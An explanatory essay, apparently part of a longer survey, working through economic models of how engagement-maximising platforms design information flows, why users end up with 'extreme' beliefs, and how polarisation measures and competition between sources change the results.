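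*Feasible Search Behavior* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2026) reaches a similar result for shopping and review sites such as Amazon and Yelp, which earn advertising money when consumers visit product or business pages. In its model, a consumer opens pages in any order she likes, each visit takes some effort, and the site decides how much each page reveals. One design of the pages makes the most profitable pattern of visits possible, whatever that pattern is, and leaves her no better off than if the pages revealed nothing. It does so by making her indifferent between all orders of search. Under a symmetry condition, the same holds for a site that also earns a commission on each sale. However, price competition between sellers lowers prices under this design, and the savings may make up for the poorer information.

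In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) study a user with no limit on how fast she can learn. The platform can divide time into blocks, which they compare to unskippable advertisements. At the end of each block, the user either learns the truth or gets another block. She is then indifferent between staying and leaving, because the time she has already spent no longer affects her choice. She may stay through several blocks and end up worse off than if she had never started.

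Without a limit on learning, the voter in the example would wait 0.5 units of time on average and then know for certain which policy is better. The wait would lower her payoff by 1, which is all her vote is worth, so she would again gain nothing. The zero gain therefore requires only that the platform controls the timing of useful information and that the user has no other source. The belief of 0.924 comes from her limited capacity to learn.

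### Decisive and suspensive signals

Plans other than a dilution sometimes reach maximum engagement too. Hébert and Zhong show that any optimal plan consists of two kinds of signal. A *decisive* signal moves the user to one of the stopping beliefs, and she leaves. A *suspensive* signal moves her belief but leaves her at least as keen to wait for a decisive signal as she was at the start.

For the voter whose prior is 0.6, the platform's stopping beliefs are 0.850 and 0.150. At 0.6 she gains nothing by waiting to reach one of these. If an article in favour of B lowers her belief in A to 0.5, she is less sure and has more reason to stay. Voting now would give her zero on average, while waiting for a signal that takes her to 0.850 or 0.150 would be worth 0.16 after subtracting the value of her time.

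A modest article in favour of A would have the opposite effect. At a belief of 0.7 she could vote at once and get 0.40 on average, while waiting would be worth only 0.32. She would leave, and the platform would lose her attention. Until the decisive signal arrives, the platform must therefore keep her belief between 0.4 and 0.6, so that she is never surer than she was at the start. It can move her belief within that range, for example by mixing weak articles on both sides.

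The voter who starts at 50:50 is as uncertain as she can be, so the platform cannot use suspensive signals on her. Even a weak article that raised her belief in A to 0.55 would make her leave, because voting at once would then be worth 0.10 to her, while waiting for a belief of 0.924 or 0.076 would be worth only 0.01. A slight lean towards A gives her vote some value, and the strong signal would now confirm that vote more often than change it. The dilution is therefore the platform's only optimal plan for this voter.

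This is also why her belief has to jump. If it moved smoothly from 0.5 to 0.924, she would leave at 0.55. In the benchmark, she does equally well whether she reaches her stopping beliefs gradually or all at once, but the platform can keep her to the end only by giving her either no evidence or strong evidence. If it had to inform her gradually, it could do no better than the benchmark.

Hébert and Zhong interpret the jumps as news articles with extreme or sensational claims, which change a reader's mind either a great deal or not at all. More measured reporting would be less profitable because it would satisfy readers too early. The comparison with news is limited, because in the model a signal that moves the voter's belief to 0.924 is right 92% of the time, and she knows this. A sensational headline may move a real reader just as far on much weaker evidence.

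### Why the platform need not bind itself

So far the platform has planned everything in advance and kept to the plan, but real platforms retrain their systems all the time. Hébert and Zhong describe the worry that a company might design a feed to offer reliable and wide-ranging content, but that later training on users' reactions might steer people into niche "rabbit holes" because this raises engagement in the short run. Users who expected this would not trust the original plan, and the platform might have to settle for less engagement.

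In their model, the platform loses nothing from this problem. A company breaks a promise when breaking it becomes more profitable than keeping it, but under a dilution the platform never owes the user anything. Until the signal arrives, her belief is unchanged and her expected gain from staying is zero. If the platform chose the best plan again at any point before then, it would choose the same one.

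Hébert and Zhong apply a very strict test of whether a platform's plan is credible. The platform may drop its plan at any time and receive the engagement it would get if users fully trusted its new one. When the plan has the user leave, she may instead stay and receive the best information she could have chosen for herself. The plan is credible if neither side gains by deviating on these terms. Hébert and Zhong prove that the platform can always reach its maximum engagement with a credible plan and that, apart from a technical exception, an optimal plan is credible exactly when the user's expected gain from staying is zero at every moment until she stops.

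This condition rules out some of the suspense. The voter whose prior is 0.6 and whose belief has just dropped to 0.5 now expects to gain 0.16 by waiting for a signal that takes her to 0.850 or 0.150. But because she is now undecided, the platform could switch to signals that take her to 0.924 or 0.076. That would raise expected engagement from 0.27 to 0.42 and reduce her gain to zero. A voter who foresees the switch will not count on the 0.16, so the original plan fails.

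In a credible plan, her belief before the decisive signal can only be 0.6 or 0.4. At 0.4 she leans towards B as strongly as she first leaned towards A, so her gain from waiting is again zero and the platform has no reason to change anything. She might read nothing relevant for a while, then see a report that reverses her leaning, another that reverses it back, and finally one that settles her vote. The simple dilution, which keeps her at 0.6 until the decisive signal, is also credible.

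Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that the platform does not need commitment, but for a different reason. Suppose that it prefers a predictable visit, perhaps because each extra minute brings in less than the one before. With no limit on learning, its best plan is to tell the voter the truth after exactly 0.5 units of time. Halfway through the wait, the truth is worth 1 to her, and she loses only 0.5 by waiting for it. The platform could then make her wait longer than it had promised, and she would stay.

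Their solution is to give her part of the information while she waits. For the voter, this could be a signal at the halfway point that moves her belief to 0.75 or 0.25. If she voted then, she would get 0.5 on average, so the rest of the truth is worth only another 0.5, exactly what she loses by waiting for it. The platform can't take back what she has learned, and she would leave if it delayed any further, so it has to keep its promise. The user becomes steadily surer as she waits, whereas under Hébert and Zhong's dilution her belief stays where it started.

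Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, extend the comparison to platforms that also care which action the user takes. They find that whether the platform uses suspense depends on its attitude to uncertain timing. If it prefers uncertainty about how long the user stays, its best plan has no suspense and tells the user when to stop and what to do. If it prefers a predictable visit length, it starts with a period of suspense in which inconclusive news keeps every user from stopping. They also use a companion result showing that, in this wider class of problems too, the platform can achieve without commitment whatever it could achieve with it.

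The main model also assumes that the platform designs its signals before it learns which policy is better, but a company with millions of posts might already know. In many models of persuasion, a sender who knows the truth may reveal it through what it chooses to send. In the earlier version of their paper, Hébert and Zhong sketch an argument that this knowledge would not change what the platform sends here. If users concluded from any departure from the usual plan that they now knew which policy was better, they would vote at once and leave. A platform that is paid for their attention would therefore stick to the dilution, whichever policy it knew to be better.

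## What extreme beliefs are, and how they differ from polarised or mistaken ones

The voter who would have stopped at a belief of 0.731 stops at 0.924 when the platform chooses her information. Hébert and Zhong generalise this result to any finite number of states and actions in Proposition 3 of their 2026 version. They prove that every belief at which a user might stop when the platform chooses her information lies outside the *convex hull* of the beliefs at which she might stop when she chooses it herself. The convex hull consists of those beliefs and all their weighted averages. With two policies, it is the range from 0.269 to 0.731, and the platform's stopping beliefs, 0.076 and 0.924, both lie outside it.

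With three policies, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty that one of the policies is best. If the benchmark user might stop at any of three points, the hull is the smaller triangle with those points as its corners, and the platform's user stops outside it.

An *extreme belief* here is one that is more extreme than the same user would have chosen. It does not have to be close to certainty. A voter who values her time at 3 per unit instead of 2 would stop at 0.66 on her own and at 0.81 with the platform, so 0.81 is an extreme belief for her. A belief of 0.88 would not be extreme for a voter who values her time at only 1 per unit, because she would read on to that point by choice. An extreme belief also does not have to be politically extreme. Someone who becomes 92% sure that a cautious compromise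 is the best policy may hold an extreme belief about a centrist position.

### Why the platform goes further than the user would

The platform's best plan maximises the user's own objective plus λ times engagement. If λ were zero, the platform would choose the benchmark plan. But the voter gains 0.24 from the benchmark plan and nothing from the platform's, so the two plans differ and λ cannot be zero.

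If the platform's user sometimes stopped with a belief inside the hull, such as 0.6, further signals could move her belief to either 0.731 or 0.269. Those signals would be worth 0.08 to her after subtracting the value of her time, and they would also increase engagement. A plan that lets her stop at 0.6 therefore cannot be the platform's best.

Now suppose she stopped exactly at 0.731. The benefit to her of slightly stronger signals there equals the value of the extra time they take. If the platform makes its signals slightly stronger, she loses almost nothing and the platform gains some engagement. So 0.731 is not the platform's best choice either, and only beliefs further out remain.

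One of Hébert and Zhong's three exceptions is a user for whom no information is worth the time, even if she picks it herself, so the platform cannot give her a good reason to stay. Another is a user who would completely rule out some state on her own, which may leave no room for a more extreme belief. The voter in the example cannot do this, because with Shannon entropy each further percentage point takes more and more time as she approaches certainty. Users do rule out states in models with no limit on learning, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's.

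The third exception occurs if the platform's earnings from further information happen to drop suddenly at exactly the beliefs the user would have chosen. Moving the user slightly beyond those beliefs would then not be worthwhile for the platform. Hébert and Zhong exclude this case by assuming that the engagement metric is smooth.

### Which beliefs become extreme depends on the engagement metric

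So far the platform has earned money from all the information the user takes in. Hébert and Zhong interpret this as a feed that shows adverts in proportion to its other content, without measuring whether anyone pays attention to them. They compare it with a feed that earns money only when users engage with the adverts, such as by clicking on them.

Suppose the voter could learn about two unrelated things: which policy is better, and whether a new phone is any good. Only the first matters to her. A feed that earns from all attention does best to leave out phone reviews, according to Proposition 4 of the same paper. Phone reviews take up as much of her capacity as policy articles and earn the platform as much, but they give her no reason to stay. If the platform replaces them with policy articles, her visit becomes more valuable to her, and the platform can use that extra value to keep her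 longer. Hébert and Zhong describe this content as "narrow but deep".

If the platform instead earns only from attention to the phone, it sends exactly the signals about the policies that she would have chosen for herself, because that is the most efficient way to make the visit worthwhile. It then uses up her whole gain by making her learn about the phone too. Her belief about the policies when she votes is 0.731 or 0.269, as in the benchmark (Proposition 5). Hébert and Zhong call this content "broad but noisy".

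This exact match depends on Shannon entropy, and they only conjecture that it holds for a wider class of measures. It also depends on the assumption that the user reads adverts that are of no use to her, because she gains nothing by ignoring them. People may do this when an advert looks like an article.

Their other example is a teacher whose student cares only about passing a test. The test has one question with two possible answers, and the course also covers a second question that is not tested. The student has the same payoffs, capacity and cost of time as the voter, and starts at 50:50 on both questions. The table's last column assumes, as they do, that the teacher's payoff rises in proportion to how far the student moves from 50:50 on the untested question. The numbers follow from their formulas.

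| | Student studies alone | Teacher values all learning | Teacher values only the untested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the favoured answer, test question | 0.731 | 0.924 | 0.731 |
| Belief in the favoured answer, untested question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Average study time | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Student's net gain | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the student's gain of 0.24 from studying alone is worth 0.12 units of her time. The teacher spends those 0.12 units on the untested question, which takes her from 0.50 to 0.74. Oddly, the teacher who values all learning covers only what is on the test, and the student's chance of a right answer rises from 73% to 92%. Hébert and Zhong write that extreme beliefs have "a more benign interpretation" in this setting. The mathematics is the same as for the platform, so whether the extra learning is harmful depends on what the person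 learns and what else they could have done with the time.

The student in the last column also has extreme beliefs by the definition in Proposition 3. She would never have studied the untested question on her own, so any belief about it other than 0.50 lies outside the hull. We therefore cannot tell from the proposition alone whether users become surer about politics. They do if the platform earns from all attention, but not if it earns only from clicks on unrelated adverts. The platform wastes their time in both cases. In an earlier draft, Hébert and Zhong suggested that real platforms earn money in both ways.

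The proof of Proposition 3 has a gap for some platforms of the second kind. One step subtracts an inequality from another that points the same way, which is not valid in general. Suppose an advertiser pays almost nothing unless a user becomes nearly certain that the phone is good or bad. Making every user that sure would take more time than users are willing to give, so the platform does best by convincing about one in six of them and leaving the others at 50:50 about the phone. The others' beliefs about the policies stop at 0.731 or 0.269, as in the benchmark, so they are not extreme. The proposition holds when every kind of information earns the platform something, as in the voter's case.

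### From "belief polarization" to "extreme beliefs"

In their 2022 version, Hébert and Zhong listed "belief polarization" among their main results in the introduction but used "extreme beliefs" in the abstract. In a later draft, they kept "belief polarization" in a section heading and described the user's stopping beliefs as "more polarized" under the platform's plan. In the 2026 version, they replaced this with "more extreme" and changed the heading to match. Polarisation is not mentioned in the final abstract but remains among the paper's keywords.

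The new name fits the model better because the model has only one user. Hébert and Zhong's chart of her stopping beliefs has one curve near the top and another near the bottom, and the platform's curves are further apart than the benchmark's. Each pair of curves shows two possible outcomes for the same person, who will end up at only one of them, although the chart looks like two camps moving apart. Studying polarisation would require adding other people to the model and deciding how their signals are related.

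### Undecided users move and committed users leave

The platform moves undecided users furthest. If voters with priors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 all receive a signal in favour of A, their beliefs stop at about 0.92, 0.85 and 0.76, so the voter who initially leaned most towards A ends up the least sure of it.

The platform also makes users who lean one way more likely to change sides. The next table gives the chance that a voter ends up voting for B, as she would estimate it before she starts.

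| Prior belief in A | Chance of voting for B in the benchmark | Chance of voting for B with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 12% |

This follows from the martingale property, which requires the voter's average belief to stay at her prior of 0.7. On the platform, her belief can rise to 0.76 on her own side or fall to 0.24 on the other, compared with 0.731 and 0.269 in the benchmark. The platform roughly doubles the small rise, from 0.03 to 0.06, but increases the large fall only from 0.43 to 0.46. The fall therefore has to become more likely to keep the average at 0.7. A voter who would hardly ever have changed her mind now does so about one time in eight.

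A voter whose belief starts at 0.731 or higher votes at once, whatever the platform offers. This threshold depends on the value of her time, and would be 0.79 if that value were 1.5 per unit. Every user whose time has a positive value has such a threshold, above which the platform has no effect.

The model is therefore a poor description of how committed people become radical. Hébert and Zhong call their result "rabbit holes", though they say they use the phrase loosely. It usually describes someone with a mild leaning who watches one video after another, each taking her a little further in the same direction. In their model, the platform takes an undecided person to a strong belief on either side, usually the correct one, in a single jump. It cannot take her further on a second visit, because more information on the same question would not be worth her time.

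Someone who reads about politics for pleasure might keep reading well after she knows enough to vote sensibly. Hébert and Zhong's general result allows for this, because it doesn't depend on why the user values information. But modelling her would require different payoffs from the voter's, so the thresholds above would no longer apply.

### Several things called polarisation

In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish nine phenomena that researchers have called polarisation and suggest ways to measure each. *SimPol* (2026), which simulates political beliefs in European countries, uses three of them: the distance between the two most extreme opinions in a population, the *dispersion* of opinions around their average (for instance, their standard deviation), and the distance between the average opinions of two groups. *SimPol* treats these measures as complementary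 because two groups can be far apart even when one of them is very small.

In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) placed 1.14 million survey respondents on common scales of political attitudes. They compared three measures in each country: how widely opinions were spread, how far they formed two separate peaks, and how closely people's positions on different issues went together. A country's rank on one measure was almost unrelated to its rank on the others. Israel and South Korea have almost the same average on social liberalism, but opinions are much more spread out in Israel (standard deviation 0.78) than in South Korea (0.30).

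How divided people are also depends on the issue. Ibrahim and colleagues found that Iraq is less divided than about 85% of countries on both social and economic issues, but more divided than 93% of them on distrust of elites. A platform could therefore increase division on one subject without affecting another, as Hébert and Zhong's two advertising cases would suggest.

Both of these studies measure opinions, whereas the voter's belief is a probability that some claim is true. Two people can be equally sure of the facts about a tax and still disagree about whether it is fair. Hébert and Zhong's model covers only questions of fact and choices like the voter's, in which everyone wants the same result but does not know how to get it.

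*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, describes *affective polarisation* as liking for one's own group and dislike of the other, based on political or social identity instead of the content of opinions. The review separates this from *perceived polarisation*, which is how far apart the public thinks the parties are. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) defines polarisation as a property of the relations between groups. By this definition, a single person can have an extreme belief but cannot be polarised. The paper estimates ideological and affective polarisation separately for 92 countries over 49 years.

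Two simple measures are useful for beliefs of the kind in Hébert and Zhong's model. *Disagreement* is the share of pairs of people who would act differently, for instance by voting for different policies. Dispersion, as above, is how widely people's beliefs are spread. One can calculate both for a population of users like the voter.

### A population of identical voters

The table shows what Hébert and Zhong's formulas imply for a case they do not study, a large population of voters who all start at 50:50, with the same payoffs, capacity and cost of time as before. Policy A is in fact better, and each voter receives her own signals, independent of everyone else's. The results are for when everyone has stopped and voted, and p is the stopping belief in the policy that a voter favours.

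| Measure | Formula | Benchmark (p = 0.731) | Platform (p = 0.924) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong votes | 1 − p | 27% | 8% |
| Disagreement (pairs who vote differently) | 2p(1 − p) | 39% | 14% |
| Gap in belief between two people who vote differently | 2p − 1 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Average gap in belief over all pairs | 2p(1 − p)(2p − 1) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Variance of beliefs | p(1 − p)(2p − 1)² | 0.042 | 0.051 |

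The platform makes mistakes much rarer. A belief of 0.924 is extreme compared with the benchmark, but it isn't exaggerated, because 92% of the people who hold such a belief are right.

However, voters who are wrong are more confident with the platform. In the benchmark, 27% of voters end up 73% sure of the worse policy. With the platform, 8% end up 92% sure of it. A journalist who interviewed only people who had voted for B would find them more convinced than they would be without the platform, and might conclude that it had misled the public because she would not see that there were fewer of them.

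Disagreement is less common on the platform than in the benchmark for the same reason that mistakes are. When most people find the right answer, most pairs of people agree. But when two people on the platform do disagree, their beliefs are almost twice as far apart as those of two people who disagree in the benchmark.

The two measures of dispersion in the last two rows both combine the number of disagreements with their size, but they move in opposite directions because they weight size differently. On the platform, the share of opposed pairs falls by a factor of about 2.8, and the gap within those pairs grows by a factor of about 1.8. The average gap over all pairs is that share multiplied by that gap, so it falls by a third. The variance depends on the square of the gap, which grows by a factor of about 3.4. This outweighs the drop in the number of opposed pairs, so the variance rises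 by a fifth.

The platform always moves users towards certainty, but this can increase or decrease the dispersion of their beliefs, depending on where they would have stopped by themselves and how far the platform can move them. There would be no dispersion if nobody learned anything, because everyone would stay at 50:50, or if everyone learned the truth. Dispersion is highest in between, when people have learned enough to form strong beliefs but not enough to agree. The average gap peaks at a stopping belief of about 0.79 and the variance at about 0.85. The next table repeats the calculation for voters who value their time differently. Each cell gives the benchmark result first and the platform result second.

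| Measure | Time costs 1.5 per unit | Time costs 2 per unit | Time costs 3 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping belief in the favoured policy | 0.79 → 0.995 | 0.73 → 0.92 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Wrong votes | 21% → 0.5% | 27% → 8% | 34% → 19% |
| Disagreement | 33% → 1% | 39% → 14% | 45% → 31% |
| Average gap over all pairs | 0.19 → 0.01 | 0.18 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.19 |
| Variance of beliefs | 0.056 → 0.005 | 0.042 → 0.051 | 0.023 → 0.059 |

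Patient users stay until the platform has moved their beliefs almost to the truth, so those beliefs end up very close together. Impatient users leave sooner, when the platform can only have moved their beliefs as far as the region where dispersion is high. Mistakes and disagreement decrease in all three columns. Researchers studying the impatient users could therefore correctly report opposite effects of the platform, an increase if they measured dispersion and a decrease if they measured disagreement.

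The calculation also depends on when one measures beliefs. After 0.11 units of time, about 77% of the platform's users with a time cost of 2 would still be waiting at 50:50, with no opinion yet, compared with 37% in a benchmark where each user waits for one strong signal.

It also matters that people's signals are independent. If the platform sent everyone the same decisive article at the same moment, there would be a 92% chance that they all became 92% sure of the better policy, and an 8% chance that they all became 92% sure of the worse one. Each person's belief would be as extreme as before, and nobody would disagree. But mistakes would no longer be limited to a small share of people, because in the 8% case the whole electorate would choose the wrong policy.

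Everyone in this population also starts from the same prior and understands how the platform selects content. Users who start from different views, or who misread what they see, may end up further apart.

### Dislike of the other side

Hébert and Zhong's user does not know what other users believe, so their model makes no prediction about affective polarisation without an added assumption about how people feel towards those who disagree with them. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) offers a theory that connects polarised opinions to these feelings. It divides voters into a left and a right group and shows that dislike between the groups rises when opinions become more polarised around the boundary between them. Other changes in the distribution of opinions can increase dislike too. It also rises when divisive issues become more salient. This salience effect has no counterpart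 in Hébert and Zhong's model, in which the voter's question is the same whether or not she uses the platform.

In the population of identical voters, whether the platform raises or lowers average dislike depends on how fast dislike grows with the distance between two people's beliefs. If dislike were proportional to that distance, then with a time cost of 2 the platform would reduce average dislike by a third, because opponents are rarer. If dislike grew with the square of the distance, so that strong opponents aroused far more hostility than mild ones, the platform would raise average dislike by a fifth.

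## Which assumptions the result depends on

The feed makes the voter in Hébert and Zhong's model stop at a belief of 0.924 instead of 0.731, and she loses the whole gain of 0.24 that she would have had from choosing her own information. Dropping an assumption often removes only one of these two effects, and the lost gain is the more robust one.

### Sudden, decisive signals

The platform's best plan moves the voter's belief from 0.5 to 0.924 in one step. Hébert and Zhong also solve the model for a platform that can only move beliefs gradually, through every intermediate value. In that version, if there are two possible states, the outcome is the same as when users choose their own information (Proposition 7).

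In the proof, a voter who chose her own information would stop when her belief reached 0.731 or 0.269, because beyond those points even the best information isn't worth her time. The platform can't offer her anything better, so she leaves the feed at the same points. A belief that moves gradually can't skip past them, so she never stops outside them. Between them, the platform earns most by taking her belief to one of the two, which is what she would have done herself. She keeps her gain of 0.24, and the platform gets 0.11 units of her time instead of 0.42.

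With more states this protection is weaker. Hébert and Zhong point out that the platform still cannot push the user past the beliefs at which she would stop, but it can move her beliefs in directions that don't matter to her. For example, if a voter has no interest in a new phone, the platform could use up her whole gain with gradual news about the phone, and then give her exactly the policy news she would have chosen. The platform can therefore waste her time without sudden signals, though it needs them to produce extreme beliefs about the policies.

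In the 2024 version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong cap the size of jumps in belief instead of ruling them out. Every stopping belief must then lie within one jump of the range in which the user would have kept reading on her own. If no item could move the voter's belief by more than 0.1, she could not stop above 0.831 or below 0.169. Hébert and Zhong don't work out the best plan for each cap, but any cap below 0.424 reduces the platform's engagement for a voter at 50:50, because the only optimal plan for her, the dilution, needs a jump of that size.

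To move her from 0.5 to 0.924, such an item must be about twelve times as likely to appear when A is better as when B is better. An article by the even-handed writer, who is right 73% of the time, is only 2.7 times as likely. A leaked document or an official count might be strong enough, but few posts about tax policy are, and a platform mostly has to choose among posts that other people have written. Two or three good articles that agree could have the same effect if she took them in as a single item, for instance in one long video. The assumption seems reasonable for scandals and breaking news, but doubtful for most policy questions.

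### A limit on how much the user can take in

Knoepfle (2024), in *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, models a reader who visits sources in rounds and can absorb any amount of information in a single visit. A source without rivals can do no better than to make her an *all-or-nothing* offer in every round. It reveals everything with a fixed probability, and otherwise reveals nothing:

chance of learning everything on a visit = cost of a visit ÷ value of knowing everything

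For the voter at 50:50, knowing the better policy is worth 1. If each visit lowers her utility by 0.1, the source reveals the truth on 10% of visits. She needs ten visits on average to learn the answer, so her expected net gain is zero.

This is a dilution in which the only signal is the truth, so the user's belief ends up no more extreme than she would have chosen. But her gain falls from 1 to 0, a larger loss than in the main model, where it falls from 0.24 to 0.

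Koh and Sanguanmoo work out every pattern of visit lengths that a platform could produce in this setting. They first show that the platform need only consider plans in which users learn the truth when they stop, and everyone still waiting at a given moment holds the same belief. The platform can convert any other plan into one of these without changing when users stop. Telling users the truth at the point where they would have stopped makes waiting more attractive. Giving everyone still waiting the same belief makes leaving less attractive, because under the original plan some of them had already learned enough to be tempted to act.

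The best of these are *block structures*, the advertisement-like blocks that each end with either the truth or another block. The platform makes the user indifferent at the start of each one:

chance of the truth at the end of a block = (length of the block × cost of time) ÷ value of the truth

With a time cost of 2, a block of 0.1 time units must reveal the truth at its end 20% of the time. After five such blocks, about a third of users are still waiting, although their total time cost already equals the value of the truth. A single block of 0.5 units would always reveal the truth at its end. Both plans keep users for 0.5 units on average and differ only in how much the waits vary.

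The best plan depends on how revenue grows with visit length. The single long block suits a platform that prefers predictable visits. If each extra minute earns more than the last, the platform prefers very short blocks, which produce a few extremely long visits. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the S-shaped pattern found in marketing research, where people barely react to the first advertisements, then react strongly, and finally stop responding. In that case, the best plan combines the other two.

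The platform treats users who already lean one way differently. A voter with a prior of 0.7 that A is better is more valuable to the platform once she is undecided. So at the first moment when she might learn anything, the platform can give her a 40% chance of seeing proof that A is better. If she sees none, she infers that A is less likely to be better than she thought, and her belief drops to 0.5. The platform can then hold her with blocks like any other undecided voter.

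Sudden signals also matter less for some kinds of question. Knoepfle gives the example of a reader who is estimating a number and whose loss is the square of her error. If her expected loss starts at 4 and she values her time at 2 an hour, a source can lower the loss by 2 every hour and finish after exactly two hours, with the improvement just offsetting her time at each moment. It is harder to keep the voter reading this way because a small piece of news is useful to her only if it might change her vote.

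A limit on how much users can learn is one of the safer assumptions for political questions, because nobody becomes certain about them in an evening. The assumption matters less for questions that a single line of text can answer, such as a football score or a shop's opening hours. A feed can delay that answer, but it can't make users more certain of it than they would have chosen to be.

### What the platform knows about each user

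Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly, and they call this a key assumption. In the earlier version of their paper, they described such knowledge combined with full control of the information flow as the state that platforms "aim to reach with unlimited data and computing power".

The paper does not solve the case of a less well-informed platform, but its formulas allow a simple test. Suppose a third of voters have a time cost of 1.5, a third 2 and a third 3, and the platform can't tell them apart, so it sends everyone the same dilution. If it aims for a stopping belief of 0.81, everybody stays and average engagement is 0.21. If it aims for 0.995, only the most patient third stay and the average is 0.22. A target of 0.92 is the best of the three, because the average rises to 0.28 even though the least patient third leave. A platform that could tailor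 its signals to each voter would average 0.43.

| Cost of time | Stopping belief in the benchmark | Stopping belief if the platform knows the cost | Stopping belief if everyone gets the same dilution | Gain from the shared dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.995 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.50 (leaves at once) | 0 |

The patient voters now keep two-thirds of the 0.31 they would have gained by choosing their own information, though their beliefs are still more extreme than they would have been under that choice. The impatient voters learn nothing and end up less sure than in the benchmark. A subtler plan might do better for the platform, but as long as the platform cannot tell users apart, it is likely to leave some users with a gain and lose others.

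Real platforms are somewhere in between. Meta and X predict what a user will do with a post, which is different from knowing how much she values voting correctly or how sure she already is. They could get closer to the limit by trial and error, showing fewer useful items until people start to leave.

### No rival sources

The voter gains nothing partly because she has only one source, and competition between sources can change this completely. Knoepfle notes that if two sources both know the whole truth, the reader learns it on her first visit. If either source held something back, the other would win the visit by offering more.

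Each source usually has only part of the information. Knoepfle's main result covers parts that are *substitutes*, meaning that each is worth more to the reader the less she has learned from the others. In this case, there is an equilibrium in which she learns everything, at least as fast as in any other equilibrium. Each source then gets attention in proportion to what its part would add if she already knew the rest.

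A reader wants to estimate next year's inflation, and her loss is again the square of her error. Her expected loss is 1 if she reads nothing and one-third if she learns all the sources' information, so the information is worth 0.67 in total. The table applies Knoepfle's formula to different ways of dividing that information equally.

| Number of sources | Value of the attention they take | Reader's gain |
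|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

If the two sources in the second row merged, the reader would lose all of her gain, even though she would still eventually receive the same information. If the number of sources grows without limit and each adds independent evidence, she learns the exact truth immediately and without giving anything up.

A user can also benefit when outlets duplicate each other. If two outlets have the same story, neither can hold her attention with information the other lacks. Knoepfle finds that she can be better off with them than with two outlets that have independent evidence, even when the shared story is somewhat less accurate than either independent one.

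Competition between sources doesn't benefit a reader when the sources' information is useful only in combination. In Knoepfle's example, two sources each know the result of a different coin toss, and the reader has to guess whether the coins match. One result alone doesn't help her guess. Once she has it, the other source can demand so much attention that she gains nothing on balance from learning the second. She foresees this, so she visits neither source.

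The reader in this model has no capacity limit, and that assumption matters. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models a decision-maker with limited attention and finds that competition between suppliers of information can overload her and leave her knowing less. For the voter, Knoepfle's logic suggests that competition would push two platforms able to send the same signals towards the benchmark, because she likes that plan best, but the proof does not cover her case.

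The assumption of a single source is hard to defend for the whole internet, where users can easily turn to a search engine. It fits better for material that only one platform has, such as posts by a user's friends. By Knoepfle's reasoning, this exclusive material is what a platform can exchange for attention.

### A constant cost of time

An hour of scrolling usually becomes less enjoyable towards the end, and other things become more urgent. Hébert and Zhong therefore extend the 2024 model so that users mind each further minute more as the visit goes on, until this eventually levels off. They can prove results only for symmetric problems, such as the voter's choice at 50:50, and for a platform that earns from all the information she takes in. They write that they have no reason to think the main results fail without symmetry.

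From some point in the visit onwards, the platform does best by acting at each moment as if the current cost were permanent. The following figures come from the constant-cost formulas.

| Current cost of time | Signals per unit of time | Belief after a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.81 |

As the voter becomes more impatient, the signals become weaker and more frequent. At each moment, the chance of a signal multiplied by its value to her equals the current cost of her time, so she doesn't have to rely on promises about what comes later. Voters who happen to wait longest end up with the least extreme beliefs and make the most mistakes. Even at a time cost of 3, though, they stop at a more extreme belief than a voter with that cost would choose for herself.

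Koh and Sanguanmoo's results, which involve no capacity limit, also hold when the cost of waiting is not constant. The only change needed is to rescale time so that every rescaled minute has the same cost.

The level of the cost may matter more than its slope. Hébert and Zhong define the cost as the value of the user's time minus her enjoyment of the platform, so it could be close to zero if the feed is fun. A voter with a cost of 0.5 would read until she was 98% sure even if she chose everything herself, so the platform could not make her belief much more extreme. The result therefore applies more to people who use a feed to find something out than to people who are there for entertainment and learn about politics by accident.

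### A user who understands the feed and can stop when she wants

In Hébert and Zhong's model, the voter knows how the platform selects content and never stays longer than she thinks worthwhile. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains differently why people might use a platform heavily but benefit little. It compares a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party, where a guest who has emptied the bowl may not want the host to refill it.

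Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having two decision-makers. *System 2* is thoughtful and looks ahead, and they take its preferences to be what the user really wants. *System 1* reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

The model has four quantities. An item is worth v on average while her interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that she is still interested. The probability that an item hooks system 1 is p, which they call its *moreishness*. A visit then has two phases. In the first she benefits, and in the second she has had enough but keeps going until an item fails to hook her. The averages are:

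gain from a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

With v = 1.3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, her interest lasts for ten items on average, and more moreish content has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Gain from a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she no longer opens the app) | 0 |

The platform in this model aims to make its user happy, but it can observe only how long she stays. As p rises, she stays longer, and the platform takes this as a sign of satisfaction. Beyond a certain value of p, she quits. The value of p that maximises her time on the platform leaves her with no gain, the same outcome as with Hébert and Zhong's profit-seeking platform.

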